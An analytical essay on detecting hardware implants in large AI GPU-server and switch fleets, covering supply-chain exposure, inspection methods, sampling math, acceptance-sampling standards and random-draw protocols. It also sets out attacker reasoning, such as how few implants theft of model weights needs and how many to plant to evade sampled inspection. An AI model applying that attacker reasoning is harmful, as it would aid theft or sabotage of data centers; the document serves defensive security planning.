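# Inspecting AI server and switch fleets for hardware tampering: sampling, cost and deterrence

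## What an AI server fleet contains and what an inspection can check

Hardware tampering is a hostile physical change to a machine, such as adding a component to a circuit board, swapping a chip for a lookalike or exchanging a whole module. An inspector can look for such changes by querying the machine electronically, comparing it with a known good one, X-raying it or taking it apart. A good laboratory can do all of this to one machine, but developers train the largest AI models on clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). These clusters contain thousands of servers and thousands of network switches. A state intelligence service might need to alter only a handful of units, so the buyer of such a fleet has to decide how many to inspect and how closely.

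### The server, the rack and the switch

An HGX-class server is built around a board of eight linked Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own version, the DGX B300, weighs 168 kg. Besides the GPUs, it contains two switch chips that link them, two CPUs, eight network cards for traffic to other servers, ten drives and twelve power supplies. Two more cards, called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors and handle storage and management traffic. The GPUs and the motherboard sit on separate trays that slide out on rails, so an inspector can reach both without taking the chassis apart.

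The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small part of the server that matters a great deal for security. It is a separate computer that administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that it runs independently of the operating system. It can change startup settings, install firmware (the low-level software inside devices) and control how the server boots. In the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a plug-in module, so it is easy to examine and to replace.

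Other companies put the same kind of GPU board into different boxes. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) lists a liquid-cooled model that is less than half as tall as the DGX B300 and has four large power supplies instead of the DGX's twelve. A photograph of one maker's server is therefore little help in checking another's.

In a rack-scale system, the whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's DGX GB200 has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two processors, and nine trays of switches that link all 72 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Two more switches carry management traffic. Copper cable cartridges run down the back, next to the coolant pipes. Metal cold plates cover the GPUs and processors, so an inspector who slides out a tray still cannot see the chips that matter most. Each compute tray, each of its two DPUs and each switch tray has a management controller (BMC),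 for a total of 63 in one rack.

The current generation, Vera Rubin, keeps the same layout of 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, with 5,000 copper cables in the rack's spine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*. NVIDIA has removed the cables, hoses and fans from inside the trays and routes the connections through circuit boards. This probably helps an inspector by leaving fewer loose parts among which to hide something, but makes inspection harder by running more of the wiring through board layers that a camera cannot see.

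Network switches are smaller than servers and easier to overlook. NVIDIA's SN5600 weighs 23.5 kg, stands 88 mm high and has 64 main sockets for pluggable network modules. It also contains a complete small computer next to the switching chip, with an Intel processor, 32 GB of memory and its own drive. A technician can remove one of the switch's power supplies while the switch keeps running.

The number of switches a cluster needs depends on its network design. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes a two-layer design for OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters. The design splits each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection into eight parallel networks and needs 6,144 switches for 131,072 GPUs, or proportionally about 4,700 for 100,000. A conventional three-layer network needs five switches for every three in this design, or about 7,800 for 100,000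 GPUs.

The table gives rough part counts for 100,000 GPUs. The middle column shows the parts in a DGX B300 multiplied by 12,500 servers, and the right-hand column shows those in a DGX GB200 multiplied by 1,389 racks.

| Object | Eight-GPU servers | 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|
| Servers or compute trays | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Trays of GPU-linking switches | none (the chips are inside the server) | 12,500 |
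| Network cards and DPUs | 125,000 | 150,000 |
| Drives | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Power supplies | 150,000 | 67,000 |
| Network switches | 4,700 to 7,800 | about half as many, at 400 Gb/s per GPU |

The fleet also contains optical modules, the plugs that turn electrical signals into light. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, counted 98,304 in one H100 cluster design just to connect the GPUs to the first layer of switches. Designs that place the switch in the same rack as the GPUs can use copper cables for these connections instead.

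### From board factory to data hall

Making a server starts with the circuit board. One company presses and etches the bare board, and the same company or another solders on the components. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) surveys the weak points of this chain and the methods for finding implants on boards. (The title refers to a Bloomberg story about spy chips on Supermicro boards, which Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied.) According to the paper, equipment makers have outsourced design, fabrication and distribution to firms around the world and have lost control over much of a board's life. Line workers, plant managers, component suppliers and subcontractors can all get access to the board while it is being made.

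The boards then go to an integrator, a company that assembles the server or rack, loads the firmware and tests the result. Its assembly workers and test engineers handle every unit with the cover off. The integrator also depends on many parts suppliers. NVIDIA counts over 80 partner companies around its current rack design. Switches arrive by a separate route. In 2024, Patel and Nishball found that most customers who chose Broadcom's switching chips bought the finished switches directly from contract manufacturers such as Celestica and the optical modules from firms such as Innolight.

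During freight, drivers, cargo handlers, warehouse staff and customs officers have custody of the crates, often out of sight of both seller and buyer. Mehta and colleagues call tampering at this stage interdiction and tampering during manufacture seeding. Seeding requires detailed knowledge of the product and a way to steer the altered units to the right customer, but it can reach many machines at once. Interdiction doesn't require steering because the crates are already addressed to the customer. It therefore suits targeted implantation, which means altering a few units for a known customer. Seeding also allows mass compromise, which means altering a large share of a batch. Weight affects how easily someone can move the equipment. A packaged DGX B300 weighs about 208 kg and needs lifting gear, whereas one person can carry a switch, and a BMC module is smaller still.

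At the data center, technicians and contractors unpack the machines, mount them and connect the cables. Cabling alone can take a long time where links run up to 50 metres across the hall, as Patel and Nishball describe. Throughout this work, people who may not work for the buyer have a reason to stand next to open racks.

Operators then keep making repairs for as long as the cluster runs. Patel and Nishball report that servers fail constantly at this scale and that operators keep spare servers running and spare parts on site. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing power supplies, fans, memory, drives, the DPU bay and the BMC module. For the rack-scale machine, NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* covers only power supplies, power-shelf management modules and cache drives. GPUs are harder to replace. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* calls for special service kits,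 which Lenovo recommends keeping on site.

When a DGX B300 part must be returned, the customer requests a return merchandise authorization (RMA) number from NVIDIA and may install only the replacement NVIDIA supplies. That replacement was made, stored and shipped separately from the server. A buyer who inspected every server on arrival would therefore still have many uninspected parts in its fleet a year later, possibly including BMC modules, which have more control over a server than almost any other part.

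### What an implant is for

An implant is a component that an attacker adds to a device, or substitutes for an original one, so that the device leaks data, gives the attacker access or fails. Mehta and colleagues also list thinned circuit traces as a possible change, so a tampered unit may contain no extra part. According to Guo and Tomlinson, states and other attackers go after data center hardware to steal intellectual property, to leave themselves a hidden way back in, or to prepare sabotage.

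The most valuable intellectual property in an AI cluster is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's involvement. Copies of the weights are stored in GPU memory and on drives, and pass through network cards and switches, so a thief needs access to one of these components and a way to get the weights out of the building.

Lasting access is a broader aim. An attacker who controls firmware keeps that control even after the operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks, and can decide later how to use it.

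Sabotage may also need few tampered units. In the clusters that Patel and Nishball described in 2024, one failed GPU, network card or optical module put a whole server out of action and could interrupt a training run. Networks have since become more robust. Araujo and colleagues report that theirs keeps jobs running through many link failures that would once have stopped them, but this does not obviously help against a server that computes slightly wrong results.

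### Four levels of checking

Attestation is the cheapest check because it runs over the network and nobody has to open the device. A chip in the device uses a secret key to sign a statement about the device's identity and firmware, and the operator compares that statement with the values the maker has published. Attestation relies on a hardware root of trust, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as an unchangeable component that verifies software before it runs. In the GB200 rack, each switch tray has a baseboard management controller (BMC) for this purpose. Attestation can reveal altered firmware or a part with the wrong identity, but not an added component that taps a wire and leaves the firmware alone, because the signed statement doesn't cover the wiring.

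The next check is a visual comparison, in which the inspector opens the unit, photographs the boards and compares them with pictures or drawings of an untouched unit. This can show added, missing or swapped components, wrong markings and signs of rework, but not what lies under a heat sink, inside a chip package or between the layers of the board.

An inspector can use X-ray imaging to see into those layers. A three-dimensional scan can trace the hidden wiring and expose a component buried in the board. Mehta and colleagues caution that X-ray images alone cannot identify the components, and that the images blur where dense and light materials meet. The scans are slow and can produce hundreds of gigabytes of data for one board. A chip with altered circuits in an ordinary package may still look normal in the scan.

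Teardown is the most thorough check. The laboratory removes the cooling plates, takes chips off the board and may open their packages. This can find nearly everything the other checks miss, although a small change among the billions of transistors in a modern chip could still go undetected. The unit is often unfit for use afterwards. A buyer can attest every machine in the fleet but can afford to tear down only a few, so the physical checks make sampling necessary.

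Factories already test boards electrically, but Mehta and colleagues explain that these tests find only implants that change a circuit point or function the test happens to cover, so a buyer cannot safely rely on them. They have more confidence in imaging, which could in principle reveal every type of implant if the inspector combines several methods. Their software for automatically recognizing components gave promising results under controlled conditions but did much worse under realistic ones, where lighting, board color and crowding vary. They did not try it on AI server boards, which are large and dense.

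Every physical check also needs a trusted reference, which engineers call a golden sample. A server board carries thousands of legitimate parts, and an inspector can't tell whether a small unmarked component belongs there just by looking at it. The golden sample may be a unit of known origin, a parts list or the original design file. Mehta and colleagues note that equipment makers usually have one and end users usually do not, so a buyer has to obtain it from the maker by contract or build it up from units it has reason to trust. Comparing the delivered servers with each other is a poor substitute, because it can expose a server that differs from the rest but not a change the attacker made to the whole batch.

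### Measuring an inspection

Three quantities describe how good a partial inspection is. The sampling fraction, n/N, is the share of a delivery of N units that the buyer inspects. Sensitivity, written s, is the probability that inspecting a tampered unit reveals the tampering. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean units that the inspection flags, for instance because the maker switched to another supplier's capacitor halfway through production.

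Sensitivity is the hardest of these to know. It depends on both the check and the implant, and Mehta and colleagues say that researchers lack test boards with known implants on which to measure it. For now, any sensitivity figure for an AI server is an assumption.

Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 servers, one of which has been tampered with. The buyer inspects 100 at random, a sampling fraction of 10%, using a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The probability of finding the tampered server is the chance that it is in the sample times the chance that the check detects it, or 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The check will also flag about two clean servers, which will need a closer examination. If the laboratory clears both and finds no implant elsewhere in the sample, the delivery could still contain a tampered server, because this inspection would miss a single one 92% of the time.

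## Theory: how many servers must be sampled to find a tampered one

A buyer who inspects a random sample of servers from a fleet of 1,000 is least likely to detect tampering when the attacker has altered only one. The more servers the attacker has altered, the more likely the sample is to include one. The buyer needs to find only one, because a single confirmed implant is reason enough to stop the installation and examine the rest. The number of servers to open therefore depends mostly on how many the attacker has altered, which the buyer doesn't know.

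### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose ten servers arrive, two of them tampered, and an inspector opens three at random. There are 120 ways to choose three servers from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight clean ones. The inspector therefore misses both tampered servers with probability 56/120, or 47%, and opens at least one of them with probability 53%.

For a delivery of N units with k tampered ones and a random sample of n, the same count gives

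P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The formula assumes that every possible set of n units is equally likely and that a tampered unit always gives itself away when the inspector opens it.

Fixing the sample first and then placing the tampered units one at a time gives the same answer. The first falls outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N, the next with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all k. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that all escape, which in the small example is 7/10 × 6/9, again 47%. With a single tampered unit, only the first fraction remains, so the chance of catching it is the sampling fraction, n/N. Each further tampered unit multiplies the chance that all escape by roughly 1 − n/N. If a buyer opens 10% of a large delivery, one tampered unit escapes 90% of the time, ten all escape about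 35% of the time, and fifty all escape about 0.5% of the time.

### How many units to open

A buyer usually starts from the other end, with a level of confidence in mind, and wants to know n. A computer can find it by trying one value after another. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived a shortcut that works on a pocket calculator:

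n ≈ (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/k))

Here β is the highest probability of a miss that the buyer will tolerate, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The shortcut replaces the k slightly different fractions in the product above with k copies of one average fraction, which makes the equation easy to solve. This slightly overstates the attacker's chance of escape, and the three authors prove that the sample is never too small. In their trials on populations of up to 10,000, it was never more than one unit too large.

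The paper is for election officials, whose problem resembles a server buyer's. Someone may have altered the electronic results in a few precincts. Officials can check any precinct by counting its paper ballots by hand, but this is expensive.

The table applies the formula to a fleet of 10,000 units at 95% confidence. The right-hand column allows for a check that misses one tampered unit in five.

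| Tampered units (k) | Share of fleet | Units to open, perfect check | Units to open, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.02% | 7,764 | 9,705 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4,507 | 5,634 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 | 3,235 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 | 368 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 36 |

Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) recommends a "Rule of Three" for getting a rough figure without a calculator. The inspector opens about 3N/k units, enough that the sample would contain three tampered ones on average. For k = 100 this gives 300, close to the exact answer. For k = 10 it gives 3,000, which is too many because the rule assumes the inspector puts each unit back and may open it again.

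By the same rule, if the attacker alters a fixed share of the units, the sample can stay the same size however large the delivery is. About 300 units are enough to detect a 1% tampering rate among 10,000 servers or among a million. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains in it, where a handful will contain a black one whether it comes from a cup or a beach. If the attacker alters a fixed number of units instead, the sample has to grow with the fleet. To find at least one of ten tampered units, the buyer must open about 26% of the fleet, which is 258 units out of 1,000, 2,588 out of 10,000 or about 25,900 out of 100,000.

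Accidental faults mostly follow the fixed-share pattern, because a badly adjusted soldering machine spoils a certain proportion of the boards that pass through it. A spy who needs ten compromised servers, however, needs the same number whatever the size of the buyer's order, so a larger cluster requires more inspections to protect.

For the same reason, a rule such as "inspect 1% of everything" has no general justification. Aslam and colleagues object to flat election audit rates such as California's on these grounds, and calculate that 1% is adequate only if at least about 300 precincts are bad. In a fleet of 10,000, a 1% sample of 100 units would have a 64% chance of catching at least one tampered server if 100 were tampered with, but only a 10% chance if ten were.

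The buyer still has to choose k. In an election, officials can work it out from the margin of victory. If the winner leads by 1% in a county of 400 equal precincts, and a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any of them, the cheat must corrupt at least ten precincts to change the result, and auditing 103 gives 95% confidence of finding at least one. Nuclear inspectors reason similarly. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency sizes its samples to find at least one falsified item if a state has falsified enough of them to obtain a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. In both cases, cheating on a smaller scale would not achieve its purpose. A server buyer has no such minimum, because an attacker may need only a handful of machines,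 or even one.

### When the check can miss

Aslam and colleagues assume that the check is always right. This is nearly true of a hand count of ballots, but may not be true of an inspection of a dense circuit board. As in the earlier 8% example, the chance of catching a single tampered server is the sensitivity s times n/N, so a buyer who opens every server still catches it only with probability s. At 80% sensitivity, a buyer can't be 95% sure of catching it with any sample size. Improving the odds further would require a better check, or a repeat inspection that tends to fail for different reasons.

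The buyer has more chances to catch the attacker when several units are tampered with. If the inspector's misses are independent, the attacker escapes with probability of about (1 − s × n/N)^k, where k is the number of tampered units, n is the number opened out of a fleet of N, and s is the sensitivity, the probability that inspecting a tampered unit reveals the tampering. To have the same chance of catching the attacker as with a perfect check, the buyer has to open about 1/s times as many units, or about 25% more at 80% sensitivity.

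Assuming that misses are independent from server to server is optimistic, however. An inspector who overlooks a part in a blurred photograph may well notice the same part in the next server, but an X-ray scan that cannot distinguish an altered chip from a genuine one will fail on every server that contains it. An attacker who has developed one good implant will probably use it throughout. In that case, s is the probability that the method can detect this kind of implant at all, and the chance of detection is s times the perfect-check probability. With s at 80%, that chance can't exceed 80% even if the attacker has altered 1,000 servers. The right-hand column of the table is therefore a best case. An attacker who can buy the same server model and test implants against the usual checks will look for one that those checks consistently miss.

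Teardown has the fewest blind spots, but it uses up the hardware. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) calculated what this means for chips, to show why taking them apart is often not a practical alternative to their own method. That method, also called TPAD, builds checking circuits into a chip so that it can report malicious changes while it runs. For the calculation, they assumed that destroying an altered chip always reveals the change, and that the buyer then stops and distrusts the whole batch.

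Wu and colleagues found that, for a 99% chance of detection, the buyer must destroy 8% of a batch of 100,000 chips if 50 are altered, 58% of a batch of 10,000 if five are altered, and 99% of a batch of 10,000 if only one is. The first two figures are slightly low. The formula gives 8.8% and 60%, while destroying 8% or 58% would give a detection chance of about 98.5% or 98.7%. Even with the corrected figures, the buyer has to destroy a far larger part of the second batch than of the first, because it contains a tenth as many altered chips, although the altered share is 0.05% in both.

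Scrapping 60% of an AI cluster to verify the rest is impractical, but teardown makes sense against an attacker who has altered a large share of a delivery. If one server in ten carries an implant, tearing down 44 servers out of 10,000 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one implant. Those teardowns could reveal a change that thousands of visual inspections would miss.

### What a clean sample proves

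Suppose the buyer opens 500 of 10,000 servers with a perfect check and finds nothing. The exact formula gives the same result if n and k are swapped, so the calculator shortcut can also find the smallest number of tampered servers that a sample of 500 would detect 95% of the time, which is 59. The buyer can therefore rule out 59 or more tampered servers with 95% confidence. However, if there were only ten, the inspection would miss all of them 60% of the time, and it would miss a single one 95% of the time.

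The 95% means that if 59 or more servers had been tampered with, a sample of this size would come up clean at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the fleet contains fewer than 59 tampered servers, which also depends on how likely tampering was in the first place. Suppose the buyer initially believed there was a 1% chance that somebody had altered ten servers and a 99% chance that none had been altered. After 500 clean inspections, the 1% falls only to 0.6%. If the buyer had suspected 100 altered servers instead of ten, the same result would have reduced the chance from 1% to less than 0.01%.

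A clean result also covers only changes that the check can detect in the delivered units at the time of inspection. It does not rule out later tampering, such as a technician installing an altered management module the next morning.

### Why factory sampling plans fit badly

Manufacturers have sampled deliveries for about a century. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) aimed to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. Their work became one of the foundations of acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts or refuses a whole delivery based on a sample. The US military wrote its own sampling tables during the Second World War and combined several sets of them in 1950. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a version in 1974 as ISO 2859, which is still in use.

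In the simplest plan, the buyer inspects a sample of n units and refuses the delivery if more than c of them, the acceptance number, are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes two defect rates that guide the choice of n and c. One is the acceptable quality level (AQL), at which the supplier wants the delivery to pass almost every time. The other is a higher, unacceptable rate at which the buyer wants it to pass only rarely. For example, a plan with n = 100 and c = 2 passes a large delivery about 92% of the time if 1% of the units are defective, and about 12% of the time if 5% are.

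A sampling plan that tolerates a few defects is reasonable for faulty capacitors, because the supplier will replace the ones that fail and finding them all in advance would cost more than the failures do. The same plan is absurd for tampering, because the buyer would accept a delivery after finding two implants in it, and would almost always accept a delivery of 10,000 units that included ten tampered ones.

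The plans rest on assumptions about where defects come from, so changing the numbers does not solve the problem. ISO notes in the 1999 edition of the standard that several of the tables are based on the assumption that nonconformities occur randomly and independently. An attacker decides which units to alter and how many, and if the sampling plan is public, can choose a number that will probably pass inspection.

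The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is for a continuing series of deliveries from one producer using one process. After a run of good results, the buyer may take smaller samples or leave some deliveries uninspected. Past deliveries are good evidence about a soldering line, but not about an intelligence service, which can leave the first ten shipments alone and alter the eleventh, when the buyer is inspecting less. ISO says the scheme is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep average quality up. That pressure may not prevent tampering on the way from the factory, because the producer may know nothing about it.

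ISO makes some allowance for more serious cases. The 1999 edition includes a caution that an agreed AQL does not entitle a supplier to knowingly deliver a bad item. For critical defects, it lets the buyer require inspection of every unit and refuse the delivery as soon as one is found. A companion standard, ISO 2859-2 (2020), covers one-off deliveries, so it is closer to the purchase of a cluster. It still sets the limit as a rate of bad units, and the buyer has about a 10% risk of accepting a delivery at that limit.

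Zero-acceptance plans set c to zero, so the buyer accepts a batch only if the random sample contains no nonconforming units. The US Department of Defense adopted this rule in *MIL-STD-1916*, which it issued in 1996 to move its suppliers away from inspection based on agreed defect rates and towards preventing defects. Zero acceptance is the right rule for confirmed implants, but it does not make a small sample more likely to include a tampered server. If ten of 10,000 servers are tampered, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 90% of the time.

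Zero acceptance also requires a way to settle false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a sample of 100 clean servers would contain at least one flagged unit 87% of the time, so a buyer who refused every delivery with a flagged unit would send back most honest ones. In practice, the buyer would examine each flagged unit more closely and refuse the delivery if that examination confirmed a single case of tampering. For the sample of 2,588 in the table, the buyer would have to examine about 52 units more closely even if none had been tampered with.

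### Who draws the sample, and when

All these calculations assume that units are selected at random. If the supplier chooses which servers to present, the results can't be generalized to the others. If the buyer draws at random but the attacker learns the selection while tampering is still possible, the attacker will alter other machines. The buyer therefore has to fix the list of units first, then draw the sample once the attacker can no longer react to it.

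Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a way to do this so that outsiders can check it. Their protocol, NoCherry, is for organizations that hold private data, such as the questions in a secret AI benchmark, and want to prove that the sample they disclose is not a flattering selection. It works as follows:

1. The data holder computes a digital fingerprint of every item, signs the list of fingerprints and registers it with several independent servers, which record the time.
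2. A public randomness beacon, run jointly by many organizations, publishes a new unpredictable value every three seconds. The value that selects the sample appears only after registration.
3. A fixed calculation turns this value and the registered list into a selection, which anyone can repeat.
4. The holder reveals the selected items, and auditors compare them with the registered fingerprints. A selected item that the holder fails to produce counts as a failure.

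The draw is fair if the beacon is secure and at least one of the registration servers that the auditor requires is honest. Karamuk and colleagues point to earlier uses of the general idea in election audits that take a publicly seeded random sample from a list of ballots fixed beforehand, and in a 2004 procedure for choosing committee members from a published pool.

Their analysis of repeated draws is especially relevant to a buyer. Suppose a data holder has 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must reveal 10%. A single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35. If the holder secretly registers five versions of the list, which might differ only in item order, and shows the auditor the most favorable result, the probability that the auditor sees no bad items rises to 0.88. NoCherry prevents this by having the auditor agree in advance on a single name for the audit, under which an honest server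 will register only one list. The auditor then asks the servers directly what they registered, so the holder cannot quietly abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. A holder who can persuade the auditor to accept a different name or identity can still try again.

The protocol's method for protecting the list is easy to apply to servers. The buyer can record the serial numbers of all delivered units, publish a fingerprint of the list while keeping the list itself confidential, and announce which future beacon value will determine the selection. Karamuk and colleagues processed a list of 100,000 items in a fraction of a second, so the protocol needs very little computation, although they have so far tested it only on local servers.

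Servers are harder to protect than data, because a data item no longer matches its fingerprint if anyone alters a single bit, but a server keeps its serial number when somebody swaps a board inside it. Once the beacon has published its value, an accomplice in the warehouse knows which units the inspectors will open and could remove an implant or exchange the whole machine. The buyer therefore needs to guard or seal the units before the draw and open the selected ones soon afterwards. Inspecting thousands of servers could take weeks, so it would be safer to draw each day's units that morning from those still unopened. The combined sample is as random as a single large draw, and the accomplice has only hours to act.

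For the same reason, the buyer should draw the sample after delivery, not at the factory gate. Drawing it at the factory would leave the freight journey unchecked and could tell an attacker along the route which crates to avoid. Any selected server that is missing, or has supposedly gone back for repair, should count as failed until someone presents it for inspection.

A buyer that inspects only for its own protection may not need a public randomness beacon. It has no motive to cheat itself, and a private random draw keeps the selection hidden from the attacker. A beacon becomes useful when a customer, an insurer or a government has to rely on the operator's inspection, or when the operator suspects its own staff.

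No sampling method can correct an incomplete list. Karamuk and colleagues stress that their protocol's proofs apply only to registered items, not to any the holder left out. The buyer therefore has to count the physical units against the list. Switches should have their own list and sample size, because an attacker may need fewer switches than servers. Spare machines in the storeroom should also be listed. Replacement parts that arrive months later won't be on the original list, so they need to be sampled as they come in.

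## Theory: a few targeted servers versus a whole tampered batch

The attacker will usually want to tamper with as few units as possible, because every extra implant costs money and gives inspectors another chance to find one. The minimum number depends on the attack's goal.

### How many units each aim takes

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) ranks attacks on AI chips by the number of chips they require. Getting around rules on AI development would take a large number, breaking rules on deployment could start with a few, and extracting a powerful model may take only one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that even the most advanced systems for shielding weights inside a processor depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights.

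*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls one server and can read the unencrypted weights on it. The attacker's remaining difficulty is sending such a large amount of data out through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

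A hardware implant might include its own means of sending stolen data out. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) altered the circuits of a wireless device so that it leaked its AI model inside its normal transmissions, and a nearby receiver reconstructed the weights. GPU servers do not normally transmit by radio, so this method may not work in a data hall, but the experiment supports the idea that one altered device can be enough to leak a model.

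The thief may need to tamper with more units if the model is large. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains that large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights across many chips. If one copy of a model occupies ten servers and each implant can read only its own server, the thief needs implants in all ten. A single implant would still be enough in a storage server that holds all the weights.

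Lasting access also takes only one implant, plus spares in case some are lost. Few would be lost to ordinary wear. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an implant in a GPU would have a 98% chance of remaining in place after five years. Planned upgrades are a bigger risk. If each implant has an even chance of surviving upgrades, relocations and inspections, five implants give a 97% chance that at least one lasts.

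The number of tampered servers needed for sabotage varies widely. The chips in a training run work in step, and Shavit notes that all of them may have to wait while one pauses, so one tampered server could stall a run or corrupt its results. But the operator would eventually remove a server that kept failing, so a long campaign would need more tampered servers. One stoppage a day for three months would take about 90 implants if each worked only once. To shrink a cluster that has 200 spare servers, the attacker would have to disable more than 200. A single tampered management machine might do more damage than any of these attacks if it could send shutdown commands to the other servers.

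The table shows the probability that a random sample of 500 from 10,000 servers includes at least one tampered unit. The minimum numbers follow from the assumptions in the third column, and nobody has measured them.

| Aim | Minimum tampered units | Main assumption | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | 1 to 10 | One unit sees the whole model, or ten see a tenth each | 5% to 40% |
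| Lasting access | 1 to 5 | Each implant has at least an even chance of surviving | 5% to 23% |
| Stalling or corrupting one training run | 1 | The operator does not find the server in time | 5% |
| Daily stoppages for three months | about 90 | Each implant works once | 99% |
| Shrinking the cluster | more than 200 | The operator has 200 spare servers | over 99.9% |

### Knowing which server goes where

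One implant is enough only if it ends up in the right machine. Tony Sager, who used to look for software flaws at the US National Security Agency, told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that someone who alters a component often cannot guarantee that the target will get it. He said attackers had therefore found it more lucrative to work on the distribution side.

Suppose 50 of a buyer's 10,000 servers will have a valuable role, such as storing the weights, and the buyer assigns the roles at random after delivery. An attacker who alters one server without knowing its role has a 0.5% chance of hitting a valuable one. By the sampling formula, the attacker would have to alter 138 servers for an even chance of hitting at least one valuable server, and about 580 for a 95% chance. With 580 altered servers, the buyer would need to open only about 50 servers to have a 95% chance of finding an altered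 one.

The attacker could use fewer implants and accept a lower chance of reaching a valuable server. The attack succeeds if at least one implant reaches a valuable server and the inspectors open none of the tampered ones. The best number of implants for each level of inspection is the one that maximizes the product of these two probabilities. The table compares this blind attacker with an informed one, who knows the servers' roles in advance and alters one valuable server.

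| Servers inspected, of 10,000 | Blind attacker's best number of implants | Blind attacker's chance of success | Informed attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 138 | 25% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 81 | 15% | 99% |
| 200 | 45 | 8% | 98% |
| 500 | 19 | 3% | 95% |

Inspecting 500 servers is unlikely to catch an informed attacker who tampers with a few targeted servers, but very likely to catch a blind attacker who tampers with a whole batch. These figures assume that the check is perfect and that the inspection sample is drawn independently of the servers' roles.

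They also assume that few servers are valuable, which is often untrue of AI clusters. If half the servers run the model for users, an implant placed without knowing the server's role has a 50% chance of reaching the weights, and random assignment achieves very little. For it to help, the operator would first have to keep the weights off most servers. *AI Security Priorities* goes much further and proposes holding the weights in a single purpose-built device. Roles can also change after delivery, because scheduling software moves jobs between servers and may load the weights onto a tampered server months later.

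### Altering the whole batch

An attacker who cannot pick out the right server might alter every one. Even a sample of one will then include a tampered server. Sager pointed out that altering every server also raises the attacker's risk of exposure, and that the implants would return huge amounts of data, which some countries are better able to sift than others. Insiders could also expose the tampering. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

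It is harder to say whether the buyer would recognize the change. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the claimed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Using a separate chip for each layer is faster but destroys many more chips. The number needed still depends on the chip's construction, not on the size of the fleet. A buyer that distrusts the designer as well as the factory must also search the design itself for a backdoor.

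### Random roles and undisclosed destinations

A buyer can make targeting harder at little cost by choosing each server's role at random after delivery and keeping the result from suppliers, shippers and most of its own staff. It should then inspect every server assigned to a valuable role. In the example above, this means opening 50 servers, which would include every implant that could do what the attacker wants. A random sample of 500 would include only one in twenty of those implants.

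The buyer can also hide where the hardware is going. Sager described the "blind buy", in which a government agency buys equipment without the seller knowing who the customer is, and called it part of a cat-and-mouse game. A buyer of 10,000 AI servers can hardly stay anonymous, since few organizations place such orders, but it could avoid telling the supplier which building or cluster each crate is for.

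Makers could help by mixing their stock. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, so that nobody can deliberately buy a compromised batch. Their concern is a customer who wants tampered chips in order to escape monitoring, but the same mixing would hinder an attacker who wants the chips to reach somebody else. If a maker mixed 100,000 servers and 50 of them ended up in valuable roles at the target, an attacker who couldn't predict which ones would have to alter about 5,800 for a 95% chance of getting at least one into those roles. Apple uses a related idea in its Private Cloud Compute service to make it hard to steer a chosen user's requests to a compromised server.

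Mixing does not protect against tampering after the customer's address is on the crate. Repairs create a similar weakness, because ordering a replacement part for a known machine may reveal where the part is going.

### Checking scarce units separately

Anyone who sees the order can tell what role some units will have. Spine switches, which connect the other switches in a network, may be a different model from the rest, as may management nodes, the machines from which administrators control the cluster. Assigning units to roles at random cannot hide these roles, so the buyer should list these units separately and, where possible, inspect them all.

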